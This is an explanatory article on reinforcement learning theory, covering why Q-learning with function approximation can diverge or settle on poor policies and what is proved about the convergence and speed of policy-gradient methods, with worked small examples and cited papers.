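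A similar condition applies to neural networks. Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, show that the TD error on a transition grows when

γ ∇Q(*s*, *a*) · ∇max Q(*s′*, *a′*) > |∇Q(*s*, *a*)|²

and that it grows exponentially if this always holds and nothing else constrains the next state's estimate. In the two-state example, the left side is 0.9 × 1 × 2 = 1.8 and the right side is 1. Wang and Ueda consider the condition a serious problem for realistic tasks, because successive states often look alike to the network and so have similar gradients.

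### Baird's counterexample

The best-known example of divergence is a star-shaped problem that Leemon Baird published in 1995. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, five outer states all lead to one inner state, and the algorithm samples all six equally often. The estimates are linear, and one shared weight contributes to every state's value and counts double in the inner state, much like *w* and 2*w* above. Updates to the outer states push the shared weight up, and five of them occur for each update to the inner state, so the weights grow without bound.

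Each state also has its own weight, so the function can represent any values for the six states, including the correct ones. A larger model would therefore not have helped.

The survey contrasts Baird's result with TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program from the same decade. TD-Gammon also combined bootstrapping with function approximation, but it learned from games played by the policy it was evaluating, so its data were on-policy. The survey concludes that any two parts of the triad are safe together. This is a good rule for linear estimates, but it can fail for nonlinear ones. In 1997, Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy gave an example where TD learning with a nonlinear function diverges even with on-policy data.

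DQN has all three parts of the triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes DQN's success to the replay buffer and target network, which made learning stable enough in practice without removing the underlying problem. In the two-state example, if the algorithm updates only the first state, a target network makes *w* grow in stages but does not stop the growth. It holds the target at 18 while *w* rises from 10 towards 18, and after the next refresh the target is 32.4.

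### Why fitting can undo the contraction

An algorithm with fewer parameters than table entries usually cannot store TQ exactly. At best, it stores the closest function its parameters can represent, a step called projection. "Closest" normally means having the smallest average squared error over the data, whereas T is guaranteed to shrink the largest error. A fit can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in a state that the data rarely include.

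Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give an example with two states, one action and no reward. Both states lead to the second. The estimates are *w* and −10*w*, the discount factor is 0.9, and 99% of the data come from the first state. Start at *w* = 1:

1. The estimates are 1 and −10, so the largest error is 10.
2. T replaces both with 0.9 × −10 = −9, so the largest error falls to 9.
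3. The best fit to these targets is *w* ≈ −4.03, which gives estimates of about −4 and 40.

The fit gets the sign right in the first state, where almost all the data are, and the largest error jumps to about 40. Each repetition of the procedure multiplies *w* by about −4. DQN would do the same if it fitted its targets completely before every refresh of the target network. Ordinary Q-learning with a step size of 0.1 does much better, because its average update takes *w* straight to 0. Lee and Lim also give an example in which complete fitting converges and Q-learning diverges, although a smaller step size would make Q-learning converge there too.

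If learning does settle, it settles where the estimates equal the best fit to their own targets. Researchers call this condition the projected Bellman equation. Unlike the original equation, it may have no solution or several. To see why, let the first state's estimate be *w* again, but give the second state two actions, with estimates 2*w* and 0. If only the first state appears in the data and its reward is *r*, the equation is

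*w* = *r* + 0.9 × max(2*w*, 0)

With *r* = 1, no value of *w* satisfies this, and the weight grows from any starting point. With *r* = −1, the solutions are *w* = −1 and *w* = 1.25. The weight converges to −1 if it starts below 1.25 and diverges if it starts above. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, prove that when the exploration policy is fixed, a broad class of one-weight problems has the same three possibilities: one stable solution, two solutions with divergence from some starting points, or no solution.

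### Proofs that restrict the data

Some convergence proofs avoid these failures by placing conditions on the exploration policy. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) identified conditions under which linear Q-learning with a fixed exploration policy converges with probability 1. Mehta and Meyn describe these conditions as very difficult to verify.

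Cai, Yang and colleagues extended this kind of result to neural networks in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (2019). They analysed a network with one hidden layer and required its weights to stay within a fixed distance of their random starting values. In a very wide network, each unit's weights then move so little that the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. As the width and the number of updates increase, the learned estimates approach the solution of the projected Bellman equation.

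The "global optima" in the title are minima of a value error, so the theorem does not directly concern expected return. It supports a claim about the best policy only if the wide network can represent the optimal action values closely. The theorem also requires an assumption about exploration that Cai and colleagues call strong. For any two settings of the weights, the mean squared difference between their estimates for the actions in the data must exceed, by some margin, γ² times the mean squared difference for the actions they rate highest.

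A one-state example shows how strict this assumption is. Two actions both return the agent to the same state with no reward, and their estimated values are *w* and 2*w*. The discount factor is 0.9, and a fixed exploration policy takes the second action with probability *p*. The assumption requires 1 + 3*p* > 0.81 × 4, so *p* must be above about 0.75. When *w* is positive, the second action has the higher estimate, so the exploration policy must already heavily favour the action that looks best. The assumption is stricter than necessary here, but it does exclude real failures, because a weight that starts positive grows on average whenever *p* is below two thirds.

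Lee and Lim offer a different test, which treats linear Q-learning as a system that switches between linear maps as its greedy policy changes. If no sequence of switches can make errors grow in the long run, the projected Bellman equation has one solution and the average update converges to it. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it must hold even for sequences of switches that learning may never produce.

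### Changing the algorithm

Another approach is to change the update. Baird proposed following the full gradient of the squared TD error. In the first two-state example, this multiplies *w* by 0.936 per update, so a starting value of 10 falls to about 5.2 after ten updates. The method descends a fixed loss, but when transitions are random it can settle on estimates that differ from Q-learning's.

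It can also be very slow. Wang and Ueda show that its learning time on a chain of states grows with the square of the chain's length, compared with linear growth for Q-learning. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (Avrachenkov, Borkar and colleagues, 2021) adapts the full gradient to DQN and handles random transitions by averaging over stored experiences of the same state and action. The paper proves that this method converges, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the parameters stay bounded.

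Wang and Ueda's alternative, C-DQN, stays closer to the original algorithm. For each transition, it computes the usual DQN loss, with a target from the target network, and the squared TD error, with a target from the current network, then uses the larger of the two. This prevents divergence because the loss never rises on a fixed dataset. Training lowers it between refreshes of the target network. A refresh makes the two networks identical, so the DQN loss becomes equal to the squared TD error. The squared TD error itself doesn't change, so the larger of the two losses cannot increase.

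"Convergent" in C-DQN's name refers to the loss, and the value estimates can still be wrong. In the first two-state example, with data from the first state only and *w* = 10, the DQN loss and the squared TD error are both 64. Raising *w* increases the squared TD error and lowering it increases the DQN loss, so *w* stays at 10. C-DQN therefore prevents the divergence but doesn't find the true value of 0.

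C-DQN learns useful policies in practice. On the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, Wang and Ueda found that it performed about as well as DQN, while the full-gradient method barely learned despite having a much smaller loss. They then made training on Space Invaders harder by randomly discarding half of the recorded transitions and using a plain squared-error loss. DQN diverged, but C-DQN learned only slightly more slowly than before.

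Target networks also have some theoretical support, but the positive results involve other changes as well. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) reports that linear Q-learning is provably stable when it combines a target network with truncation, which cuts estimates off at a fixed limit. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, for example, all true values lie between −10 and 10, so cutting off estimates outside that range loses nothing. The accuracy guarantee holds only up to the error of the approximation. A target network alone adds less than one might expect. Meyn (2023) points out in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* that if learning with decaying step sizes converges, its limit must solve the projected Bellman equation with or without a target network.

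### Keeping the weights bounded

Meyn also proved that linear Q-learning can remain stable without any change to its update, which had been an open question for about three decades. The proof changes the exploration policy instead. With a small probability ε, the agent acts at random. Otherwise it draws an action from a softmax whose scores are the estimates multiplied by

κ₀ / max(1, |*w*|)

where |*w*| is the length of the weight vector and κ₀ is a constant. Once the weights are large, doubling them all leaves the action probabilities unchanged. For small enough ε and large enough κ₀, the weights eventually stay below a fixed bound with probability 1, and the projected Bellman equation has at least one solution.

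The one-state example with estimates *w* and 2*w* shows why both constants matter. With κ₀ = 5 and ε = 0.05, the agent takes the second action about 97% of the time whenever *w* is at least 1, which is well above two thirds, so the weight shrinks. With κ₀ = 0.5, it takes that action only about 62% of the time, and the weight grows. The exploration policy therefore has to favour the greedy action strongly enough to keep the data close to on-policy. It also has to keep exploring and to change smoothly as the weights change, and a purely greedy policy does neither.

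Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, added a rate at which the expected squared length of the weights falls to within a fixed bound. The algorithm they analysed uses no target network, replay buffer or penalty on large weights. They also analysed tabular Q-learning with a similar exploration policy. In the tabular case the error goes to zero, whereas the linear result only limits the size of the weights.

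*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up, strengthened this to rates that hold with probability 1. The classical Robbins-Siegmund theorem covers random quantities that would shrink on average without small disturbances, and it requires the disturbances to have a finite sum. In linear Q-learning, the disturbances are proportional to the step sizes, whose sum is infinite, so the theorem does not apply. The paper shows that disturbances of this size can stop a process from approaching a bounded set. Its example jumps with probability 1/*n* at step *n*, and the jumps grow as the fourth root of *n*, so ever-larger jumps keep occurring. Linear Q-learning cannot jump like this, because the step size and the current size of the weights limit each change. With that limit as an extra assumption, the process does approach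 a bounded set.

These results cover linear estimates and a particular exploration policy, while DQN uses a neural network and usually explores with epsilon-greedy. Even where the results apply, the weights may never settle. Mehta and Meyn prove that a single weight converges under the exploration policy these results cover, but it may converge to any of several solutions. With two weights, existing theory doesn't rule out the weights cycling forever, and with more than two, their behaviour can be even more complicated.

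It also does not guarantee a unique answer, even if the function can represent the optimal action values exactly. Mehta and Meyn constructed such a problem with two states, two actions and two weights, and found two stable solutions under the stabilising policy. They ran Q-learning 500 times from the same starting weights, chosen to lie between the two solutions. About half the runs approached the optimal values, and the rest approached the other solution, which is equally stable but gives a different greedy policy.

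## How Q-learning can settle on a bad policy

Divergence is easy to notice because the estimates grow without limit. Q-learning can also fail while its estimates stay small and its updates shrink towards zero. This failure usually involves a feedback loop between the estimates and the data. The weights determine which action has the highest estimate. The agent usually takes that action, so most of the data come from it, and the data determine how the weights change.

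When Q-values are stored in a table, the loop does no lasting harm as long as the agent keeps exploring, because data about one action change only that action's estimate. When actions share network weights, data about the favoured action also change the estimates for actions the agent rarely tries.

### The loop with a single weight

Take again the agent that chooses once between A, which pays 1, and B, which pays 0.8, and must estimate them as *w* and 2*w*. When it saw both actions equally often, the best fit was *w* = 0.52. Now let it collect its own data with epsilon-greedy exploration and epsilon set to 0.1. Half of its random choices land on the greedy action anyway, so it takes that action 95% of the time. If *p* is the probability of taking A, the average update is proportional to

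*p*(1 − *w*) + 2(1 − *p*)(0.8 − 2*w*)

and this is zero at

*w* = (*p* + 1.6(1 − *p*)) / (*p* + 4(1 − *p*)).

If *w* starts at −1, the estimates for A and B are −1 and −2, so A is greedy and the agent earns 0.99 per choice on average. With *p* = 0.95, the updates move *w* towards 0.90. When *w* passes zero, B's estimate becomes higher than A's, so *p* drops to 0.05 and the updates move *w* towards 0.41, where it settles. The agent now takes B 95% of the time and earns 0.81 per choice on average, so training has converged on a worse policy than the one it started with.

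The final estimates are about 0.41 for A and 0.82 for B. The estimate for B is nearly right. The estimate for A is badly wrong, but the average error is small because only 5% of the data concern A. Someone who monitored only the loss would think training had gone well.

With these rewards, any mixture of data would make B greedy, so the loop affects only where *w* stops. It matters more with other rewards:

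| Reward for A | Reward for B | Where *w* heads while A is greedy | Where *w* heads while B is greedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.41 | settles on B, the worse action |
| −1 | 0.8 | −0.76 | 0.38 | keeps whichever action is greedy at the start |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.76 | −0.38 | switches between A and B indefinitely |

The greedy action is A when *w* is negative and B when *w* is positive. When the reward is −1 for A and 0.8 for B, an agent that starts with a negative *w* keeps choosing A most of the time. Its occasional trials of B raise *w*, but the far more frequent trials of A lower it again.

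When the reward is 1 for A and −0.8 for B, training on data from either action makes the other look better, so the greedy action keeps switching. The weight *w* stays near zero, A is the greedy action about 63% of the time, and the agent's average reward is about 0.31 per choice. The average would be 0.91 if A were always the greedy action. Smaller steps bring *w* closer to zero but don't stop the switching.

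### Three outcomes from one starting point

Gopalan and Thoppe (2026), in *Does DQN Learn?*, found all of these outcomes in problems with two states, two actions and two weights. In one problem, some setting of the weights gives the optimal action values exactly. They ran a linear version of DQN on it several times from the same starting weights. One run reached the optimal values, one settled on a suboptimal policy, and one kept switching between two suboptimal policies. The runs used a replay buffer that held only ten transitions and a target network that was at most eight updates old.

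The two weights can be plotted as a point on a plane. There are four policies that always take the same action in a given state, and each is greedy in one wedge of the plane, called its greedy region. The average update at each point can be drawn as an arrow, and together these arrows form a vector field. Within a region, the arrows change smoothly and lead towards a single point, which Gopalan and Thoppe call the region's landmark. At the border between two regions, the greedy policy changes, so the data change abruptly and the vector field is discontinuous.

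A landmark inside its own region is a resting point, because the weights can reach it without changing the policy and then stay there. The best policy in this problem has such a landmark, at weights 1 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy is worth about 2.58 from the first state and 1.91 from the second. The second-best policy also has such a landmark, but that policy is worth only 0.39 and −0.55.

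The remaining two policies are the worst, with values of about −1.34 and −1.52 for one and −2.38 and −2.76 for the other. Each has its landmark in the other's region. Near the border between the two regions, the arrows on both sides point towards it, so the weights cannot leave it. They slide along the border until the movement in that direction also cancels out. The weights then stay almost still while the greedy policy flips back and forth, as happened at *w* = 0 in the single-weight example. Since the three runs began from the same weights, randomness in the data determined which of these endings each one reached.

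Gopalan and Thoppe also proved a general result about where such learning can end. Standard theory replaces the noisy updates with a smooth flow along the arrows, but this fails where the arrows change abruptly at a border, so they let the flow there follow any weighted average of the arrows on either side. If the step sizes decrease suitably and the weights stay bounded, the weights approach a set within which this flow can remain forever. In the problem above, the only such sets are the two landmarks, the sliding point and one unstable point, which noise would eventually push the weights away from. They assumed that each state is drawn from the distribution the current policy would produce, as it might be with an idealised replay buffer.

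The jumps alone are not enough to cause failure. Tabular Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration has them too, but it still reaches the optimal values because the arrows on both sides of every border reduce the largest error in the table.

In another of their problems, every run converges to the same estimates, whatever the starting weights, because the arrows in three of the regions lead into the fourth, which contains its own landmark. The policy in that region is the worst of the four. With a discount factor of 0.75, it is worth about −4.36 from the first state and −1.86 from the second, compared with −0.34 and 0.72 for the best policy. The best policy is greedy for some settings of the weights, but Q-learning moves away from all of them, so an agent that started with it would lose it through training.

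Gopalan and Thoppe also ran DQN with neural networks and found that it often returned a policy worse than its initial one, even when it could visit every state and action infinitely often. This result was frequent in the problems they tested, which are not a sample of the tasks people use DQN for.

### Chattering

Geoffrey Gordon described endless switching of this kind in 1996 and called it chattering. He studied SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the one with the highest estimate. In his example, the agent goes up or down from a starting state to one of two middle states. Its next move ends the episode, with a reward of 2 from the upper state or 1 from the lower. The learner must use one shared estimate for the two middle states.

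Suppose the agent favours going down. Most episodes end with a reward of 1, so the shared estimate falls. The estimate for going down soon falls too, because the agent updates it often, but the estimate for going up is rarely updated and falls more slowly. Going up then looks better, and the agent switches. The shared estimate now rises, and both routes' estimates approach it, so a few unlucky episodes can make going down look better again.

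Gordon later proved that SARSA's weights end up in a bounded region, but Young and Sutton (2020) point out in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* that this gives little indication of how good the policies in that region are. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that with decreasing step sizes the estimates in Gordon's example would converge to a common value, which could differ between runs. The greedy policy could still keep switching, because it depends on which estimate is slightly larger.

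Replacing epsilon-greedy exploration with a smooth policy such as softmax removes the jumps. In the single-weight example where A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −0.8, a softmax policy with a temperature of 0.1 lets *w* settle at about −0.035. Learning now stops, but the policy is still poor because the agent takes A only about 59% of the time. Young and Sutton note that smooth policies guarantee that a resting point exists in a broad class of methods, but there may be several.

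### Bad policies with perfect estimates along the path

Young and Sutton showed that neither bootstrapping nor noise is needed for these failures. In their examples, an agent at A can go left through B and D or right through C and E before the episode ends. Going left earns 0 and going right earns 2. Because of the function approximation, B and E share one estimate, and C and D share another.

Their simplest algorithm alternates between two steps. It fits the estimates to the true returns of the current policy, using only states that this policy visits, and then makes the policy greedy. The fit is always exact, because the two states on either path have separate estimates. But the estimate for the first state on the path not taken is just the value of a later state on the path taken. Depending on when the rewards arrive, this has three different effects:

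| Example | Estimates of B and C while going left | Estimates of B and C while going right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | switches after every fit |
| Two resting points | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | keeps the path it starts on |
| Worst case | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | ends on the left path |

In the worst case, the agent settles on the worse of the two policies even though its estimates have no error on any state it visits. If the agent goes right, the last move on that path pays 3, so E is worth 3 and C is worth 2. B shares E's estimate, so it looks better than C, and the agent switches to the left path. There it correctly learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth −1. C shares D's estimate, so the right path now looks worse and the agent never returns to it.

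This algorithm changes its policy all at once. To test whether more gradual learning would avoid the problem, Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods 30 times on each example. One actor-critic method trained its critic on complete returns and the other used bootstrapping. In the worst-case example, all three algorithms consistently converged to the inferior policy. Q-learning at first moved towards the better path, then dropped it as its estimates improved. In the oscillating example, Q-learning switched back and forth between the two paths, while both actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of them.

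The actor-critic results are relevant to comparing Q-learning with policy gradients because actor-critic methods are policy-gradient methods, and their learned critics misdirected their updates. REINFORCE avoids this failure because it estimates the gradient from returns and does not need a value function.

Young and Sutton also trained DQN on versions of these problems in which each state had its own interval on a line, so no two states had the same input. A network with two hidden units can divide the line into only about three flat sections, enough to get the values right along one path but not both. In the worst case, this network usually settled on the inferior policy, but in 7 of 30 runs its estimates for the two actions became similar and its policy oscillated. In the example with two resting points, many runs first approached the inferior policy, but all of them eventually reached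 the better one. A network with four hidden units performed well on all three problems, although it learned the worst case very slowly.

### Missing, multiple and unreachable solutions

The resting points in these examples solve the projected Bellman equation. Here the agent's policy affects the data behind that equation, so changing the weights can change the equation. In the single-weight example, the equation has one solution when the rewards are 1 and 0.8, two when they are −1 and 0.8, and none when they are 1 and −0.8. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) says that learning may move away from a solution even when one exists. It also says that variants of Q-learning guaranteed to converge under fairly general conditions tend to reach biased solutions without good performance guarantees.

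The amount of exploration can also change the number of solutions. When A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −0.8, a solution appears once epsilon exceeds about 0.77, and A is correctly the greedy action in it. When the rewards are −1 and 0.8, the bad solution disappears at the same threshold. More exploration helps in both cases, but the agent must act at random more than three quarters of the time.

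Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning*, studied this effect with bootstrapping included. One of their examples has a single state, two actions with rewards of 0.5 and 0.48, and a discount factor of 0.99. As epsilon changes, the projected Bellman equation goes from having no solution to having one or several. Here the random choices affect both the learning targets and the data.

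More exploration can also add a solution that Q-learning cannot converge to. In another of Lim and Lee's examples, the only solution at low epsilon gives a suboptimal policy, and Q-learning converges to it. Above an epsilon of roughly 0.1, there is also a solution that gives the optimal policy, but it is unstable because the average updates nearby do not bring the weights back to it. The solution *w* = 1.25 in an earlier example was unstable in the same way.

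Smaller steps do not fix this kind of instability, although they do fix the overshooting in Lee and Lim's example, where Q-learning diverges but complete fitting converges. In that example, a single state leads back to itself with no reward, the estimate is 10*w* and the discount factor is 0.9. With a step size of 0.5, each update multiplies *w* by −4, but Q-learning converges with any step size below 0.2.

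Lim and Lee give a condition under which linear Q-learning with a fixed exploration policy has exactly one solution and converges to it with probability 1, but they point out that this solution may still give a suboptimal policy. The condition requires each weight to reduce its own error more strongly than the other weights can increase it.

### Plans that no available policy can carry out

Another source of error in Q-learning is that the target uses the action with the highest estimated value in each state separately, even when no single setting of the weights could make all those actions greedy at once. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier named the resulting error delusional bias in 2018.

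Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 only by going right in one room and then left in the next. In both rooms, its value estimate is *w* for left and −*w* for right, where *w* is a learned weight. Any nonzero *w* makes the same action greedy in both rooms, so no greedy policy earns the reward. With *w* = 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target for going right in the first room is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because left has the higher estimate in the second room. The target is calculated as if the agent could go right and then left, but any weight that makes it go left in the second room also makes it go left in the first.

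Lu and colleagues built an example in which, for some values of epsilon, this leads Q-learning to a policy worse than the best one its features can represent. Young and Sutton say delusional bias is closely related to their own examples, because in both cases a change to the greedy policy undermines the estimates that led to it. Their examples show that similar failures can occur without bootstrapping, so correcting the target alone would not prevent all of them.

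### What tiny problems can establish

All these problems are tiny, and most were designed to make Q-learning fail. They still refute the claim that Q-learning with function approximation always reaches the best available policy, and even the weaker claim that training always improves on the initial policy. But they don't show how often Q-learning fails in general. Gopalan and Thoppe conclude that practitioners should expect unreliable behaviour unless a problem has favourable structure, and how many practical tasks have such structure is an empirical question. Deep Q-networks on Atari frequently change their greedy actions, which researchers call policy churn, but their scores can still rise while this happens.

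It is also unclear to what extent larger networks solve the problem. The four-unit network's success suggests that extra capacity can help, and a separate weight for every action value would remove the sharing. But Gopalan and Thoppe's problem with three outcomes shows that being able to represent the optimal values exactly is not enough. Young and Sutton add that Atari may be an unusually easy case. An Atari game typically occupies 2 to 4 kilobytes, while an agent with a million parameters needs about 4,000 kilobytes. An agent in the physical world would be far smaller than its environment, so it would have to share estimates between many situations, including some it rarely visits.

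## What is proved about policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods change the policy in the direction that most quickly increases expected return. If the gradient is exact and the step is small enough, an update cannot make the policy worse, whereas Q-learning's updates did in several examples above. But training may end at a policy that does not maximise expected return.

Researchers have proved that policy gradient ascent converges to an optimal policy if the policy has a separate softmax score for every action in every state, the gradients are exact, and an episode can start in any state. Practical training usually meets none of these conditions. Even when they all hold, convergence can take too long to be practical.

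### Why a table has no false summits

Gradient ascent is easiest to analyse when the objective is concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere. Expected return is not concave in the softmax scores, even with one state and two actions with rewards 1 and 0. If *t* is the first action's score minus the second's, the expected reward is 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)), an S-shaped curve. Its slope is 0.25 at *t* = 0 but only about 0.007 at *t* = −5. The curve still rises everywhere, so an agent that keeps following the gradient will approach the maximum reward of 1.

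With more states, the outcome also depends on where the agent goes. In the altered corridor, the upper exit gives a reward of 0.5, the lower exit gives 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. "Always go up" was a local optimum when one number set the probability of going down in every cell. If each cell has its own probability instead, and training again starts from "always go up", the cells are worth 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405, from top to bottom. Going down from the bottom cell would earn 1, so its advantage is 0.595. Going down from the middle cell looks worse than going up, because the agent would then turn round in the bottom cell and earn only about 0.36.

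The agent can therefore improve only by changing what it does in the bottom cell. If every episode starts in the middle, it never visits that cell, so the gradient there is zero and the policy doesn't change. If episodes start in all three cells, the agent learns to go down from the bottom. Going down from the middle is then worth 0.9, so the agent learns to do that too, and then to go down from the top.

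Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, turned this reasoning into a general bound. It starts from an identity for the gap between the best policy and the current one. The gap equals the sum, over the states that the best policy visits, of its discounted visits times the current policy's advantage for the best policy's action. From the middle of the corridor, the best policy visits the middle cell and then the bottom cell, so the gap is

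1 × (−0.0855) + 0.9 × 0.595 = 0.45

which matches the difference between 0.9 and 0.45. The gradient contains the same advantages, but it weights them by the current policy's visits. Let G be the sum of the current policy's visits times the largest advantage in each state, and let D be the largest ratio between the best policy's visits to a state and the current policy's. Then

gap ≤ D × G.

If the policy's parameters are the action probabilities, G is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts for any change of policy. A policy with no predicted improvement therefore has no gap, provided that D is finite. This property is called gradient domination, and it rules out local maxima that are worse than the global maximum. If episodes start in each cell equally often, G is 0.595 / 3 ≈ 0.198 and D is 0.9 / (1/3) = 2.7, so the bound is about 0.54, compared with a true gap of 0.45. If every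 episode starts in the middle cell, D is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the gap.

A softmax policy needs a further argument, because the gradient on an action's score is

visits to the state × probability of the action × advantage of the action.

The gradient on an action's score can be small because the action is rare, even if the action is much better than the alternatives. Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent still reaches the optimal value in every state, as long as every state has some chance of starting an episode and the step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8, with rewards between 0 and 1. They first show that no update lowers the value of any state, so the values approach limits. If some action were still better than its state's limiting value, its probability would have to shrink to zero, because the gradient must vanish as the values converge. But the gradient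 on that action's score would eventually stay positive, so the score would keep rising. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that these two consequences contradict each other.

They left open whether the result holds when episodes never start in some states. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so the gradient for a rarely visited state is tiny but not zero. They built an example from a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each, where only the far end gives a reward and only one action leads towards it. If H = 1,000 and the agent takes that action with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient with respect to the action probabilities is smaller than 10^−119, while the return is at least 125 below the best possible. Even computing the gradient exactly is little help, since a computer could hardly distinguish it from zero. The difficulty is specific to methods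 that follow the gradient, because algorithms designed to explore can solve such chains with a manageable number of samples.

### How long the climb takes

Plateaus can occur even with a single state. Suppose that an agent chooses between three actions, and that its expected reward is currently 0.892:

| Reward | Probability | Advantage | Gradient on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.0011 |
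| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.0078 |
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.892 | −0.0089 |

The best action has by far the largest advantage, but the agent rarely takes it, so its score rises only about a seventh as fast as the second-best action's, and its probability falls. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, that probability drops to just under 0.006 in about 500 updates, while expected reward rises to about 0.899. By then the worst action has become so rare that the second-best action is barely better than average, and the best action's probability starts to rise. It overtakes the second-best action's after about 2,000 updates.

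The rarer the best action is, the longer the policy takes to favour it. Once the worst action's probability is close to zero, the best action needs roughly 5/*p* updates to become the most probable, where *p* is the best action's probability. At *p* = 0.0001 that is 50,000 updates. At *p* = 0 the gradient is zero whatever reward the action would give, so the updates don't raise the probability of an action the policy never tries.

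The uneven start causes the trouble in this example. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) report in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that with one state, exact gradients and a uniform starting policy, the best action's probability never falls below its initial value. A pretrained language model, however, starts with very uneven probabilities.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that such a start can make training extremely slow even when the model is good. Their problem has a single prompt and a separate score for every response, and the starting model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. REINFORCE with exact gradients raises expected reward at every step, but to get within ε of the best reward, it must pass through a stage where the chance of an optimal response is exponentially small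 in 1/√ε. They call this coverage collapse. The number of updates needed grows at least in proportion to the inverse of that chance. By comparison, drawing 100 responses from the starting model and keeping the best one would miss the optimum at most about once in 80 million attempts.

Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty doesn't prevent the collapse in this problem. It has to be weak enough to let the policy get close to the optimum, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back strongly only after the optimal response has become exponentially rare.

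With many states, a uniform start is no protection either. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved a lower bound for an agent with exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and an equal chance of starting in every state. For any discount factor γ above 0.96 and any sufficiently large number of states |S|, they construct a problem with at most three actions per state. If the step size η is below (1 − γ)²/5, gradient ascent needs at least

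(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07, where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent is itself exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent.

The construction is a chain in which the policy has to learn the right action in each main state in order. Each state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. If one state took 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The corridor example suggests why delays can compound in this way. Going down from the middle has a negative advantage until the policy has learned the right action in the bottom cell, and until then the probability of going down shrinks. The longer this takes, the less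 likely the policy is to choose the right action when its advantage turns positive.

The natural policy gradient avoids these plateaus by rescaling the gradient. In a softmax table, it changes each score in proportion to the action's advantage, regardless of how often the state is visited or how probable the action is. In the three-action example with a step size of 1, the best action's score gains 0.1 on the second best's with every update and overtakes it after 46 updates instead of 2,000. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this method gets within ε of the best return in at most 2 / ((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states and actions there are. With a discount factor of 0.99 and returns of up to 100, getting within 1 of the best return takes at most 20,000 updates.

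### Learning from sampled actions

An agent in training sees only the reward of the action it took. To apply the natural gradient, it can divide that reward by the action's probability and add the result to the action's score. This update is correct on average, but the method can permanently fail to find the reward-maximising policy.

When the three-action example is run this way with a step size of 1, the agent has a 0.98 probability of drawing the second-best action first. If it does, the update adds 0.9 / 0.98 ≈ 0.92 to that action's score. The chance of drawing anything else falls from 2% to about 0.8%, then to 0.3% after another such draw, and keeps shrinking at a similar rate. These chances add up to about 3.4%, so the agent has a probability of about 97% of drawing the second-best action forever. Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that, when all rewards are positive, this method has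 some chance of settling permanently on any of the available actions, including the worst.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls such behaviour committal. An update is committal if it makes the agent more likely to repeat the action it just took, however good or bad that action was. The baseline largely determines whether this happens. In one of the paper's experiments, two actions gave rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1, so even the worse action scored 1 above the baseline. Chung and colleagues ran the natural gradient 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this, because drawing the worse action would then have made it less likely, so every update would have favoured the better one.

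Baselines can reduce the variance of the updates without changing their average, but the average and variance don't determine which policy learning reaches. In a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the minimum-variance baseline can lie below 0.7, so picking the second-best action makes it more likely to be picked again. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient with this baseline can converge to a suboptimal policy, whereas another baseline with larger variance leads to the best policy with probability 1. They also compared baselines the same distance above and below the minimum-variance one, which have equal variance. Some runs with the lower baseline ended at the second-best action, but every run they plotted with the higher one reached the best. Another remedy is to collect data with a separate policy that keeps trying every action often enough.

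The plain softmax gradient concentrates probability on one action more slowly. Drawing an action changes its score in proportion to the total probability of the other actions, so the updates shrink as the action's probability approaches 1. Even if the agent drew the same action every time, the chance of drawing another would fall no faster than in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* updates. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent will eventually try another action. In the natural-gradient example, the chances shrank geometrically and their sum was finite.

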